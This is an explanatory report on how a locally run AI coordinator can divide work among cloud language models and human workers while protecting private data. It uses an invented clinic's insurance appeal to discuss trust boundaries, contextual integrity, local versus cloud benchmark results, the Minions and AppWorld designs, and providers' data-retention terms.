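# Delegating work from a local AI coordinator to several cloud language models and human workers: reliability, trust and privacy

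## The parties, the data and the boundary between them

A local coordinator is a language model that runs on hardware its user controls, such as a laptop or an office server. It splits a job into subtasks and chooses a model or person for each one. This choice is called routing. Some subtasks stay on the machine. The coordinator sends others over the network to outside models, which are language models that other companies run, and it may give some to people.

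People accept this complication because their own devices can run small models but not the strongest ones. Radovič, Canini and Pejović (2026), in *Should SLMs Be in the Driver's Seat?*, compared models of different sizes on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks that an agent carries out through a person's apps. Each model worked in a loop, issuing a command, reading the output and choosing the next command. No model with fewer than five billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) completed more than 5.9% of the standard tasks or 3.8% of the harder ones, and those with fewer than two billion completed none. A 12-billion-parameter model reached 73%, but its weights alone take up about 6 GB even when compressed, which is too much for the phones and similar devices that the study had in mind. A clinic or law firm can run a model of that size on an office computer with a good graphics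 card, but not the largest models.

Running the same loop on a cloud model solves the problem of ability but exposes private data. The output of every command goes into the model's working text, so an agent that lists a person's emails also uploads them, and Radovič and colleagues describe a continuous flow of personal content off the device. *PAAC* (2026), a design for sharing agent work between device and cloud, starts from the same trade-off, in which agents on the device protect private data but reason poorly. Researchers have tried several ways around it. Minions keeps long documents on the device while a cloud model divides up the work, and other systems use a local rewriter to remove private details from a request before it leaves the device.

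### Who takes part

The user sets the job and is responsible for the result. The coordinator divides the job into parts. Human workers do some parts, and providers, the companies that run the outside models, do others. The coordinator often reaches the providers through a gateway, which is software or a service that forwards requests and replies, usually so that one account and one message format work for several models.

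In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) allow either party to be a human or an AI system, so an AI system can delegate work to a person. They argue that delegation is more than dividing a task, because it also assigns authority, responsibility and accountability for the outcome. A local coordinator partly separates authority from responsibility, because a language model assigns the work while the person or organisation that owns the machine remains responsible. For example, if the coordinator sends a diagnosis to the wrong company, its owner has disclosed that diagnosis.

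### An invented example: the clinic's appeal

Consider a medical clinic. The clinic and all its numbers are invented. Its computer holds one patient's file, 120,000 tokens long, and an insurer has refused to pay for the patient's treatment. The clinic must write an appeal, which takes four steps:

1. Extract the treatment history from the file.
2. Find the rule in the insurance policy that applies.
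3. Draft the letter.
4. Have a human translator check a letter from a foreign hospital.

Three outside models, each from a different company, are available. Each of the four steps, including the translator's, is assumed to be correct 95% of the time. This figure is not based on any measurement.

A token is the unit of text that language models read and produce, sometimes a whole word and sometimes part of one. OpenAI's rule of thumb is three-quarters of an English word per token, which makes the file about 90,000 words long. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts 100 tokens at 60 to 80 words, which gives a range of 72,000 to 96,000 words, still the length of a novel. The ratio differs between languages, so the foreign letter may take more tokens than an English letter with the same contents. Providers commonly charge by the token for both input and output, so the clinic has a reason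 besides privacy not to send the whole file with every question.

The four steps need very different amounts of the file. Extraction needs all of it. Finding the policy rule requires the policy, the diagnosis and the name of the treatment, and the translator needs a single letter. Tomašev and colleagues call this property contextuality: a task that depends on a lot of sensitive background exposes more private data, while one that needs little can go to a helper the delegator trusts less. By this measure, the case for keeping a step on the clinic's computer is strongest for extraction.

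### One request, out and back

Suppose that the coordinator sends the second step, the search for the policy rule, to an outside model. It first composes a message on the clinic's computer with the policy text, the diagnosis and the treatment. Until the message is sent, only the clinic's staff and software can read, keep or change it. Designers of such systems usually assume this. *Ask Without Telling* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of how a local model can consult a cloud model discreetly, assumes that every local component behaves as intended and excludes compromised devices from its analysis. Malicious software on the clinic's computer would defeat every later protection.

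The coordinator sends the message through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for one program to request a service from another. The request normally includes a key that identifies the paying account, so the company that issued the key knows which customer sent the request even if the text contains no names.

The message is encrypted as it crosses the network, usually with TLS (Transport Layer Security), which also protects ordinary web pages. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla) lists three properties of the channel: the server proves its identity, only the two endpoints can see the data, and nobody can modify the data in transit without detection. These properties should hold even against an attacker who controls the whole network. TLS does not hide the length of the data, although the endpoints can add padding. An eavesdropper on the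 clinic's line can therefore tell roughly how much text the clinic sent, and so distinguish a short question from a 90,000-word file.

A gateway that the clinic rents as a service is typically the endpoint of the clinic's TLS connection. It decrypts the message, then opens a second encrypted connection to the provider. Between the two connections, the gateway can read, store and alter the text in either direction, and TLS gives neither the clinic nor the provider a way to detect this. A hostile gateway can therefore do considerable damage. The clinic avoids this particular exposure if it runs the gateway software on its own machine.

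The provider has to decrypt the text because a large model can only process a request it can read. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 description of a cloud system for AI requests from Apple devices, notes that this rules out the end-to-end encryption that protects private messaging. The text can also be exposed outside the model. A load balancer, which spreads incoming traffic over many servers, may end the TLS connection and log thousands of requests during troubleshooting. Administrators have far-reaching access during an outage, which is why criminals try to steal their credentials. Outside researchers generally cannot verify a provider's promise not to log requests. Apple listed these weaknesses while promoting its own alternative, but they follow from how cloud services work, whether or not Apple's remedy is a good one.

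The request may also go beyond the provider. The provider may rent its machines from another company, or a gateway may pass the request to a reseller. Tomašev and colleagues describe such a chain, in which A delegates to B and B delegates to C. Each has a contract with the next, but A may have no contract with C and no way to monitor it, and B may prefer not to reveal who its supplier is. A then depends on B's reports about C.

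The reply comes back by the same route, and the provider and the gateway can each read, keep or change it before it reaches the coordinator. TLS confirms that the reply arrived as the gateway sent it, but not that the gateway sent what the model produced. Encryption also does not prevent a human reader, such as the translator in step four, from remembering, copying or misreading a letter.

### The trust boundary and the transcript

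The trust boundary is the line past which the user no longer controls who reads, keeps or changes the data. Security engineers use the term for any line between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust, and Microsoft's *Trust boundary* gives connections to third-party services as one example. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* advises that data crossing a trust boundary may need validation, so the clinic has to be careful about what comes in as well as what goes out.

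The clinic draws the boundary around its own computer. Apple draws it around the servers whose software the user's device has checked before sending anything. The load balancers are outside that boundary and do not have the keys to decrypt requests. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple extends the scheme to machines in Google's data centres. On this view, technical enforcement can replace physical possession, so the boundary can include hardware in another company's building. How far a user should rely on enforcement instead of possession depends on how good the checks are.

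The transcript is everything that one outside party sees over all the rounds of a job. Wang and colleagues define privacy over the whole transcript, because a provider can store the messages and analyse them together. The clinic might mention a drug in one request, a side effect in the next and a region in a third. Each detail is harmless alone, but together they could single out a patient. Splitting the requests among three providers gives each provider a shorter transcript, but sending them all through one rented gateway removes this benefit, because the gateway's transcript then contains every request.

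A transcript can also reveal the task intent, meaning what the user is trying to do and in what setting. In the main example from Wang and colleagues, a health authority asks how to allocate scarce medical supplies among hospitals and replaces every name and quantity with a placeholder. A reader can still guess that there is an emergency. Similarly, the clinic's request for help with an appeal would reveal a dispute with an insurer.

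### Right answers, disclosures and tampering

The clinic can ask whether a reply is correct, who learned what in the process of obtaining it, and whether anyone could have altered it. A good result on one of these questions is little evidence of a good result on the others. A provider may identify the correct policy rule but keep the diagnosis on file for years. A reply may arrive unaltered but cite a rule that the insurer withdrew last spring. A gateway may substitute a cheaper model without telling the clinic, and that model may still answer the question correctly.

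Cryptographers already separate privacy from correctness. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) deals with secure multiparty computation, where parties who distrust each other compute a joint result from their private inputs. Privacy means that nobody learns more than the output, and correctness means that the output is what the agreed function gives. Correctness in this sense settles the clinic's question about tampering, but it does not guarantee that the answer is right, because a faithfully executed model can still be wrong about the policy. An ordinary API call fails this standard of privacy because the provider receives its customer's input in readable form.

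How much protection the clinic needs depends on how it expects the other parties to behave. An honest-but-curious (or semi-honest) party follows the rules of the exchange but infers whatever it can from the messages it receives. A malicious party may do anything, including changing replies, lying about which model produced them and ignoring its own terms of service. Wang and colleagues assume an honest-but-curious cloud, so their results do not extend to a malicious provider. Aumann and Lindell consider the honest-but-curious assumption weak, suitable mainly for parties who essentially trust each other and worry about accidental leaks. Protocols that guard against malicious parties give much stronger protection but, at least when they wrote, were usually too slow for practical use.

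They therefore proposed a type in between, the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat only if it expects not to be caught. They think this fits many businesses, which have reputations to lose. Their protocols have a deterrence factor ε between 0 and 1. If a party's strategy would cheat successfully with probability *p*, the honest parties catch it with probability at least ε × *p*. If ε is 0.5 and *p* is 0.8, the chance of being caught is at least 0.4.

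A large AI company looks much like a covert adversary, but the clinic can't rely on the company's concern for its reputation, because fear of exposure restrains a company only where exposure is possible. Only specially built protocols have a deterrence factor, and an ordinary API call has none. The clinic might notice a switch to a weaker model, because the replies could change, but it could not tell from the replies that the provider had kept a copy of the request. It is therefore safer for the clinic to assume that the provider could keep anything it receives in readable form.

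### When a disclosure is proper

We still need a way to tell which disclosures are wrong, since some are necessary. There can be no appeal, for example, unless the clinic sends medical details to the insurer. The theory that computer scientists most often use here is contextual integrity, which the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Its central demand, in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004), is that gathering and passing on information should fit the norms of the setting it belongs to. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. A flow that fits the norms therefore does not reduce privacy, even though the information is no longer secret.

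Five elements describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person whom the information is about), the kind of information, and the terms of transfer, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. Consent is a familiar example of such terms. Others are confidentiality, a legal duty, a sale, or a judge's warrant. For the invented clinic, four flows might look like this:

| Sender | Recipient | Subject | Kind of information | Terms of transfer |
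|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Clinic's doctor | Patient | Symptoms, history | In confidence, for treatment |
| Clinic | Insurer | Patient | Diagnosis, treatment history | Under the policy, to decide the claim |
| Clinic | Provider of an outside model | Patient | Diagnosis, treatment history | The provider's terms of service |
| Clinic | Translator | Patient, foreign doctor | Hospital letter | A confidentiality agreement |

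The insurer and the provider receive the same facts about the same person, but the recipient and the terms differ. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026), which applies the theory to AI companies that report users to the authorities, states that a change in even one element makes a different flow, which needs its own justification. A patient's permission for the insurer to see the history therefore doesn't extend to a model company. The paper also counts other people whom a user writes about as subjects, like the foreign doctor in the table.

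A new kind of flow can still be proper. Nissenbaum presumes in favour of established norms, then weighs the interests of those affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. These purposes matter especially in health care, because patients who fear that their information will be passed on may lie to their doctors or stay away. An appeal that wins a patient treatment also serves those purposes. So the clinic could defend using an outside model, most plausibly if it sends little information and obtains strict terms.

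One objection to the theory is that its five elements do not cover how the recipient uses the information. The clinic, for example, would care whether an AI provider used the diagnosis to answer the question or to train its next model. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged adding "use" as another element, noting how often it appears in American privacy rules for health and finance, and Nissenbaum writes that she is increasingly persuaded. Even without that element, the clinic can write the permitted use into the terms of transfer.

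Repeated requests also need care, because together they can reveal more than each does alone. *Judging Before Propagation* (2026) applies the five elements of contextual integrity to groups of AI agents that pass information among themselves. A language model checks whether each proposed message, combined with what the recipient already has, would reveal something the recipient should not know. Earlier disclosures do not justify further ones. A coordinator that followed this approach would have to keep a record of what each provider had received.

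*The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critique, calls contextual integrity perhaps the dominant account of privacy among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science. It also notes that American state privacy statutes still rest largely on notice and choice, under which a company announces its practices and the customer accepts or declines them. For the design of a coordinator, the theory's main consequence is that what counts as sensitive depends on the user, the task and the surrounding context, so no single list of categories can fix it in advance. *PAAC* reaches the same conclusion from the engineering side. A filter that removes names and dates from every message would remove facts the appeal needs from the insurer's copy, and might still leave more in the provider's copy than the provider should have.

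## Dividing the work between the device and the cloud

The clinic should start by asking whether its own computer can do the whole job, because then it would have no disclosure to justify. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2026) built OpenJarvis, a framework for running a personal assistant on the user's own machine. In *Personal AI, On Personal Devices*, they compared local models with three cloud models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Their comparison of May 2026 used 508 tasks from eight benchmarks, with five runs of each configuration.

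### How close local models come

The best single local model, Qwen3.5-122B, averaged 80.3%, against 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, the best cloud model. It has 122 billion parameters and needs a workstation with a lot of memory. Qwen3.5-9B, which has nine billion and runs on an ordinary desktop computer, averaged 67.4%. The averages hide large differences between kinds of work (all scores are percentages):

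| Benchmark | Work tested | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-122B | Best local model | Best cloud model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolCall-15 | Calling software tools | 53.3 | 60.0 | 63.0 | 53.3 |
| PinchBench | Calendar, email and similar agent tasks | 96.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 48.5 | 78.6 | 99.1 | 93.9 |
| τ-Bench V2 | Customer service for airlines and shops | 77.1 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 90.8 |
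| τ²-Bench Telecom | Technical support | 75.3 | 86.2 | 86.2 | 100.0 |
| GAIA | General questions that need search and reasoning | 35.0 | 55.0 | 55.7 | 62.0 |
| DeepResearchBench | Expert research reports | 75.8 | 80.5 | 80.5 | 95.9 |
| LiveResearchBench | Research reports from the live web | 77.5 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 96.2 |

Local models match or beat the cloud models on four of the eight benchmarks, but only if the user picks the best local model for each. Qwen3.5-122B by itself does so on three, and one of these, PinchBench, is so easy that all three cloud models scored 100%. The cloud models lead on technical support, research and hard general questions. Saad-Falcon and colleagues warn that five runs are too few to measure differences under five points precisely, so the average gap of 3.2 points is uncertain. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, graded some of the answers, and incomplete tool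 connections lowered some of the cloud scores.

The study estimates that API fees fall by a factor of about 800, from 0.9 cents per query with Claude Opus 4.6 to roughly a thousandth of a cent. This excludes hardware and electricity. A Mac Studio that can run the 122-billion-parameter model cost $3,499 in April 2026, which would pay for about 389,000 cloud queries at the study's average price, or more than ten years of use at 100 queries a day. An office that sends very long files would recover the purchase price sooner, but a small clinic would buy such a machine mainly for privacy.

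Speed also depends on the machine. Local configurations finished whole agent tasks about four times faster than cloud ones. But a $999 Mac Mini running the nine-billion-parameter model took 90 seconds just to read 32,000 tokens. At that rate, the clinic's file, assumed to be 120,000 tokens, would take about five and a half minutes. The Mac Studio read 32,000 tokens in about six seconds, even with the larger model.

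Replacing the cloud model in an existing assistant with a small local one also requires adapting the assistant's prompts, tool descriptions and memory settings. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with Qwen3.5-9B in OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, two popular agent programs, accuracy fell by 25 to 39 points. The developers had fitted these parts of the programs to a strong cloud model. When the researchers adapted them to the small model, the loss shrank to between 5.6 and 16.5 points. In OpenClaw, for example, the PinchBench score fell from 96.0% to 62.3% after the swap and rose to 88.4% after the adaptation. The GAIA score recovered less, which the researchers attribute to the limited deep reasoning of a nine-billion-parameter model.

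A cloud model can help with this adaptation. In what the paper calls LLM-guided spec search, the cloud model reads records of the local assistant's failures and proposes changes to its prompts, tools, settings or weights. The system keeps a change only if it raises the score on the kind of task that was failing, measured on examples set aside for testing, and lowers the score on no other kind by more than one point. The search raised Qwen3.5-9B's average score from 67.4% to 82.3%, using the result from the best of three cloud models on each benchmark. The median cost was $15.60 per benchmark. The finished assistant makes no calls to a cloud model, but the search uploads records of past work after a filter has removed sensitive details. The clinic could avoid uploading real records by running the search on invented patient files. It would need a set of these with known correct answers to test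 whether each change helped.

If the local assistant does well enough on such a test, the clinic has no reason to delegate. If it fails on some steps, the clinic has to decide which part of the work to hand over, and there are at least three ways to divide it:

| Division | Who plans | Who reads the private data | What leaves the device | What comes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local planner | The coordinator | The coordinator, and outside models for the parts it sends them | One request per delegated subtask | Answers |
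| Outside planner, local reader | An outside model | A local model | The question and the extracts that the local model returns | Instructions or code, then the answer |
| Outside programmer | An outside model, before it sees any data | The program and a local model | The user's request and error messages | A program |

### The coordinator plans and outside models work

In the arrangement described so far, the coordinator splits the job, sends some parts to outside models, and combines the answers. An outside model doesn't see the rest of the job. OpenJarvis can work this way, with a cloud model as one of the assistant's tools and a scanner that checks outgoing requests for personal details, although Saad-Falcon and colleagues switched that option off for their main results.

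Planning the work on the device is attractive because the coordinator can withhold the purpose of the job and most of the data from the outside models. But the local model has to plan well. If it divides the work badly, it can send the wrong paragraph to the wrong company, or ruin the result even when every outside model answers its own part correctly.

Very small models failed at almost all of AppWorld's everyday app tasks. Radovič and colleagues also had a nine-billion-parameter model choose each action, and it completed 45.2% of the standard tasks, against 57.1% for a 122-billion-parameter model of the same family. They argue that small models struggle as their working text grows, even when they only have to pick one tool from a few dozen descriptions. Small models can do better under narrow conditions. TinyAgent, an earlier system that they discuss, made models of one to seven billion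 parameters competitive with GPT-4 Turbo, but it offered only 16 tools, required specially prepared training data and could not recover from a wrong plan. Researchers have also trained models specifically to orchestrate others, which is mainly relevant to choosing among outside models.

A planner's performance depends on more than its size. The best planner in the AppWorld study was Qwen3.6-27B, which completed 81.0% of the standard tasks, far more than the larger but older Qwen3.5-122B. The study treats it as the cloud model because it would not fit on a phone, but the researchers ran it on a single data-centre graphics card. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-27B, a model of the same size, on a $949 card at about 17 tokens per second. A clinic can therefore run a much better planner on an office machine than on a phone. However, AppWorld measures whether an agent completes its task,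 so a model that scores well may still be careless about what it tells outsiders.

Access to a strong cloud model does not fully make up for weakness on the device. *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026) describes a test in which agents on devices shared a limited number of steps. At each step an agent could act, message another agent or consult a cloud model. A single agent with unlimited consultations did worse than two agents that never consulted the cloud. In *When Cloud Agents Meet Device Agents*, Rainone, Belli and colleagues (2026) adapted two multi-agent designs so that small local models and large cloud models could work together. The small models benefited, but the best design varied greatly with the task, and spending more on the strongest models did not reliably improve the results. The clinic therefore can't choose a division of work from published averages and has to test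 the candidates on its own tasks.

### The outside model plans and the local model reads

*Minions* (Narayan, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) reverses the roles, so that an outside model directs the work but only the local model has access to the document. The researchers used GPT-4o as the outside model and Llama and Qwen2.5 models, with one to eight billion parameters, on the device. They tested questions about financial reports, long patient records and scientific papers. They wanted to reduce cloud costs and did not study privacy.

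In Minion, the simpler of the paper's two protocols, both models get the question, but only the local model gets the document. They exchange messages until the cloud model gives a final answer. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the device, Minion cost 30.4 times less than sending the whole document to GPT-4o and reached 87% of GPT-4o's accuracy (63.0% against 72.4%).

The 87% figure overstates how much the conversation helped, because the local model alone already got 44.4% right. The conversation recovered about two-thirds of the difference between the two models. On the scientific papers, it lowered accuracy from 53.8% for the local model alone to 45.0% for the pair.

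Narayan and colleagues traced the losses to two weaknesses of small models, which they measured with a three-billion-parameter Llama. The small model had trouble following instructions with several parts, which the outside model tended to give. Splitting these instructions into separate requests improved the small model's performance by 56 points. It also did worse on long texts. On a simple extraction task, its performance fell by 13% as the text grew from under 1,000 tokens to over 65,000, about half the length of the clinic's file.

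The second protocol, MinionS, gives the local model short texts and simple instructions:

1. The outside model gets the question without the document. It writes a short Python program that cuts the document into pieces and pairs each piece with a one-step instruction, such as to extract the total revenue for 2015.
2. The device runs the program, and the local model works through the resulting jobs in parallel. For each one, it returns an answer with an explanation and a citation, or abstains if the piece does not contain the information. The device discards the abstentions.
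3. The outside model reads the remaining answers. It then gives a final answer or starts another round with new instructions.

The program splits up the document on the device, so the outside model does not need to see it for this step. Fewer than fifteen lines of code can produce hundreds of jobs. With the same eight-billion-parameter model, MinionS reached 97.9% of GPT-4o's accuracy at a cost 5.7 times lower. On the patient records, which are the closest match to the clinic's file, MinionS answered 74.0% of questions correctly, compared with 74.8% for GPT-4o with the full record and 46.8% for the local model alone. A one-billion-parameter model recovered only about half of GPT-4o's accuracy, so the local model still has to be competent.

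Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are a poor guide to what the clinic would get today. MinionS appears to work better with newer models. Narayan and colleagues estimate that it would have averaged 26% with the best models available in 2023, compared with 66% with those of early 2025.

Privacy depends largely on what the local model sends back. In an example with assumed numbers, a program cuts the clinic's file into 60 pieces and asks four questions of each, which makes 240 jobs. If 30 of them produce answers of 100 tokens each, the provider receives 3,000 tokens, or 2.5% of the file. Those tokens contain the diagnosis, drugs, dates and side effects, with supporting quotations, which is most of what an outsider would want to know. The basic Minions protocol sends these answers to the provider in readable form, while an encrypted version restricts who can read them in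 the cloud.

Better answers also tend to require more disclosure. When Narayan and colleagues cut documents into pieces of five pages instead of 100, accuracy rose by 11.7 points and the outside model read 2.41 times as much text. Raising the number of tasks per round from one to 16 improved accuracy by as much as 14 points and doubled the amount of text the outside model read. Some of the extra text probably repeats facts the provider already has, so the harm may grow more slowly than the amount of text. A clinic that tuned MinionS for accuracy alone would still disclose more without noticing.

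A simpler alternative is to have a search program on the device pick out the relevant passages and send only those. On the financial reports, sending 50 or more passages gave better answers than sending the whole document. This method did worse than MinionS at summarising novels, where the relevant information is scattered through the text, as it would be in a treatment history. Sending whole passages also reveals the text around the relevant sentence, which in a medical file could mention a relative's illness.

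Checking the work can also expose data. Yi, Hu and colleagues point out in *EcoAgent* that when a cloud model verifies what an agent did on a phone, the phone has to upload screenshots. In their system, a cloud model writes the plan and the conditions that should hold before and after each step. A small model on the phone carries out the steps and compares the results with those conditions, so the checking stays on the device.

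### The outside model writes a program

The AppWorld study, from October 2026, goes further by not involving the outside model while the task runs. The device sends the user's request to the outside model, which chooses the app functions needed and writes a complete Python program. The program then runs on the device, where the data is.

An ordinary program cannot interpret text that its author has never seen. In one of the study's examples, a user asks to repay a friend for groceries, and the amount appears somewhere in a text conversation. The outside model wrote a 17-step program for this, and 16 of the steps were routine, such as finding the contact and sending the payment. The remaining step, reading the amount, required a language model because a fixed search pattern could have picked up a different sum from the conversation.

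Radovič and colleagues therefore gave the programs a function that asks a small local model one question. The program supplies the question, the relevant data and the type of answer it expects, such as a number or a choice from a list. The local model answers and keeps no memory of the exchange. If it cannot find the answer, it must report this rather than guess, and the program stops with an error unless it allows for a missing value. The device then sends the error message to the outside model, which writes a new version, up to a limit of five attempts.

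The researchers tried three planners, with a nine-billion-parameter model answering the questions on the device. These are the percentages of the 168 standard tasks that each arrangement completed:

| Planner | Program alone | Program with local questions | Planner reads all data in the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 33.3 | 38.7 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 42.3 | 52.4 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 45.8 | 60.7 | 81.0 |

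With the best planner, the local questions raised success from 45.8% to 60.7%. The same planner reached 81.0% when it could read everything, so keeping the data on the device still lowered success by about 20 points. On the 417 harder tasks, success rose less, from 36.2% to 41.5%, compared with 59.2% when the planner saw the data. The researchers ran each configuration once, and the standard errors on the standard tasks are between three and four points, so the modest gain for Qwen3-Coder-Next could be due to chance. A small part of the improvement came from the new design's longer instructions to the planner, since success rose slightly even on tasks that never used the local model.

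When a two-billion-parameter model answered the questions, the best planner's programs completed 61.3% of the tasks, about the same as with the larger model. Models of that size had failed as planners. This is the clearest evidence that a small model can answer questions about a text reliably even if it cannot plan, provided that each question is narrow and comes with the right piece of text.

Much of the remaining difficulty is in repairing failed programs. When the local model could not find the requested information, the next version of the program had the same kind of error 55.6% of the time. The outside model receives a report that something was missing but no description of the data, and a better explanation would have to describe private content. Failed attempts can also have real effects, because a program may send a message before it fails. Radovič and colleagues found that this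 made little difference to their scores, but it would matter to a clinic that sent an insurer the same letter twice.

Private data can still reach the provider through the user's request and through error messages. The study assumes that the request contains nothing private, which would be false if the clinic typed in the patient's name and diagnosis. Among 2,917 errors on the harder tasks, the researchers found 12 (0.4%) that contained the text of messages, notes or files. Most of the others revealed less, such as a date or the fact that a certain file does not exist, though for a clinic even a file name may identify a patient. The researchers plan to have the local model remove private details from error messages before they leave the device, but have not yet tested this.

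This design and MinionS both run code from an outside model next to private data, so a hostile provider could also write code that copies the data out. The clinic should not give such code unrestricted access to its network.

### A commercial version

In June 2026, the AI search company Perplexity announced an orchestrator that automatically assigns each task either to models on the user's computer or to larger ones in the cloud, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity announces hybrid AI system that decides what runs locally*. Financial documents and health information are supposed to stay on the computer, while demanding tasks go to the cloud. Perplexity said it would add the system to Personal Computer, its always-on agent, from July.

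Perplexity showed the orchestrator at the Computex trade fair, and heise online's *Perplexity automatically distributes AI computing power between device and cloud* judged that other providers had not yet matched the demonstration. Perplexity and Intel, which presented the system together, both have commercial reasons to promote the idea. The Next Web notes that Perplexity can serve more users at lower cost if users' own computers do some of the work, and that Intel sells the processors for those computers.

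Perplexity has since released a related app, Portable Computer, which NVIDIA announced on 25 August. It runs an agent on the DGX Spark, a small NVIDIA desktop machine that cost $4,699 in April. A local agent is useful to people who can afford the machine, but its release does not show that the orchestrator sorts tasks correctly. It is unclear whether the July version arrived on schedule and whether anyone outside the company has measured it. The most useful measurement would be how often the system sends the cloud a document that its user would have kept on the device.

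The rule that The Decoder reports also doesn't cover the hardest case, a task that is both sensitive and demanding, such as the clinic's appeal. Better hardware makes such cases rarer, and NVIDIA's *Sparks Fly* (2026) states that two linked DGX Sparks can run DeepSeek v4 Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters. In an office with a single ordinary computer, the coordinator has to split such a task between the device and the cloud.

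### The clinic's four steps

Extracting the treatment history should stay on the clinic's computer, since it requires the whole file. The small Llama model's low score on patient records suggests that a model should not be given the entire file at once. The coordinator can split the file into short pieces and ask one simple question about each, as MinionS does, but combine the answers locally. If it cannot write a good program for this, the clinic can ask an outside model for one that lists treatments and dates from a folder of medical notes, without mentioning any patient. The clinic should test the program on an invented file and keep any error messages from the real file on its own machine. Narayan and colleagues used GPT-4o to combine the answers, so their accuracy figures do not apply to an all-local version, which the clinic would have to check against files whose contents its staff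 already know.

To find the policy rule, the coordinator should plan the work and an outside model should read the policy, which is the insurer's document and may contain nothing about the patient. The coordinator could send the policy and ask for every rule on a broad class of treatments, then compare those rules with the diagnosis locally. The outside model's provider would learn the insurer and the class of treatment. If the comparison is too hard for the local model, the coordinator can send the diagnosis and the treatment in a second request.

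Drafting the letter falls between these two. An outside model can write the argument around the policy rule, leaving labelled blanks for the medical facts, which the coordinator can fill in. But an appeal is persuasive because of its particulars, and a letter written without them may read like a form letter. The clinic could begin with a local draft and pay for outside help only if a staff member finds it too weak. The coordinator would then send only the few facts the argument depends on, not the whole extracted history.

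The translator's step needs no outside model. The coordinator finds the foreign hospital's letter in the file and can draft a rough translation on the clinic's computer for the translator to correct. It must send the translator the letter and the draft, but nothing else from the file.

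## Checking what a provider does with the data and which model answers

Before the coordinator sends anything, someone at the clinic has to decide which providers it may use. That person needs to know how long each company keeps requests, whether it trains models on them, which other companies handle them, and whether the advertised model produces the answers. The clinic can learn very little of this from the replies, so it has to rely on four kinds of assurance.

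A promise is a term in a policy or contract, and the clinic can enforce it only if it learns of a breach. A legal duty binds the provider whatever the contract says, and a regulator can punish violations. An audit is an inspection by an outside expert and covers a limited period. A technical proof lets the clinic's own computer check a fact before sending any data.

| What the clinic needs to know | What the answer usually rests on | Can the clinic check it? |
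|---|---|---|
| How long the provider keeps requests | Promise | No |
| Whether it trains models on them | Promise | No |
| Which other companies process them | Legal duty and a published list | Only by reading the list |
| Whether staff follow the security rules | Audit | Usually only through the auditor's report |
| Which program receives the request | Technical proof, where the provider offers one | Yes, before sending |
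| Which model answers | Promise, sometimes technical proof | Partly, with statistical tests |

### How long providers keep requests

The main providers promise not to train on their business customers' API data without permission. OpenAI has applied this rule to its API since March 2023. *Zero data retention in the Gemini Developer API* limits Google's promise to paid services, so a clinic trying the free version should use invented patient data.

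A provider that does not train on requests may still store them, mainly to detect abuse. The periods below come from OpenAI, Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Google's *Abuse monitoring* and the terms that Google publishes for its cloud customers:

| Service | Ordinary requests | Requests flagged as possible abuse |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if reasonably necessary to prevent harm |
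| Anthropic API, most models | No storage by default | Up to 2 years |
| Anthropic API, strongest models | At least 30 days | Up to 2 years |
| Gemini Developer API | 55 days | Google employees may read them |
| Gemini on Google Cloud, standard online terms | Temporary caches of up to 24 hours | Up to 90 days |
| OpenAI's main models on Google Cloud | Up to 30 days | Google employees may read them |

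Anthropic's documents differ on the second row. *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives 30 days as the limit for keeping API inputs and outputs, while the developer documentation states that Anthropic does not keep conversations by default. The clinic should ask for its contract to state the retention period. Anthropic also keeps the safety scores of flagged conversations for up to seven years.

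These periods cover abuse monitoring, but some features also store data for the customer's convenience. OpenAI's Responses API, one of its two main ways to request text, saves responses for at least 30 days unless the request turns storage off. OpenAI keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they reach an expiry date the customer set. If a coordinator uploads the hospital letter as a file, sets no expiry date and never deletes it, OpenAI keeps the copy indefinitely.

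### What zero retention leaves out

Many business customers can ask for zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts or responses after it has answered. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all require approval first. Each of their contracts contains exceptions, so the provider may still store some data.

Some features cannot work without storage. Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days and data from its code execution tool for up to 30. If a customer with zero retention uses one of these features, Anthropic's API accepts the request and stores the data under the feature's own policy. The API is stricter with American health data. HIPAA, the United States health privacy law, requires a clinic to sign a contract called a business associate agreement with an outside company that processes patient data for it. Once a clinic has signed one with Anthropic and enabled the matching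 settings, the API rejects most requests that use an ineligible feature. Under zero retention, the customer has to avoid features that store data, which a clinic can do by giving the coordinator a short list of permitted features and blocking all others.

Private details can also lose protection when they appear in the part of a request that sets the reply's format. A coordinator often asks for a reply in a fixed structure, such as a date followed by one drug from a list, and sends a schema that describes it. Anthropic caches these schemas separately from the conversation for up to 24 hours after their last use, without the protections it gives to health data, and tells customers to keep patient information out of them. A coordinator that listed the patient's own drugs as the permitted answers would break this rule even if the text of the prompt contained no private details.

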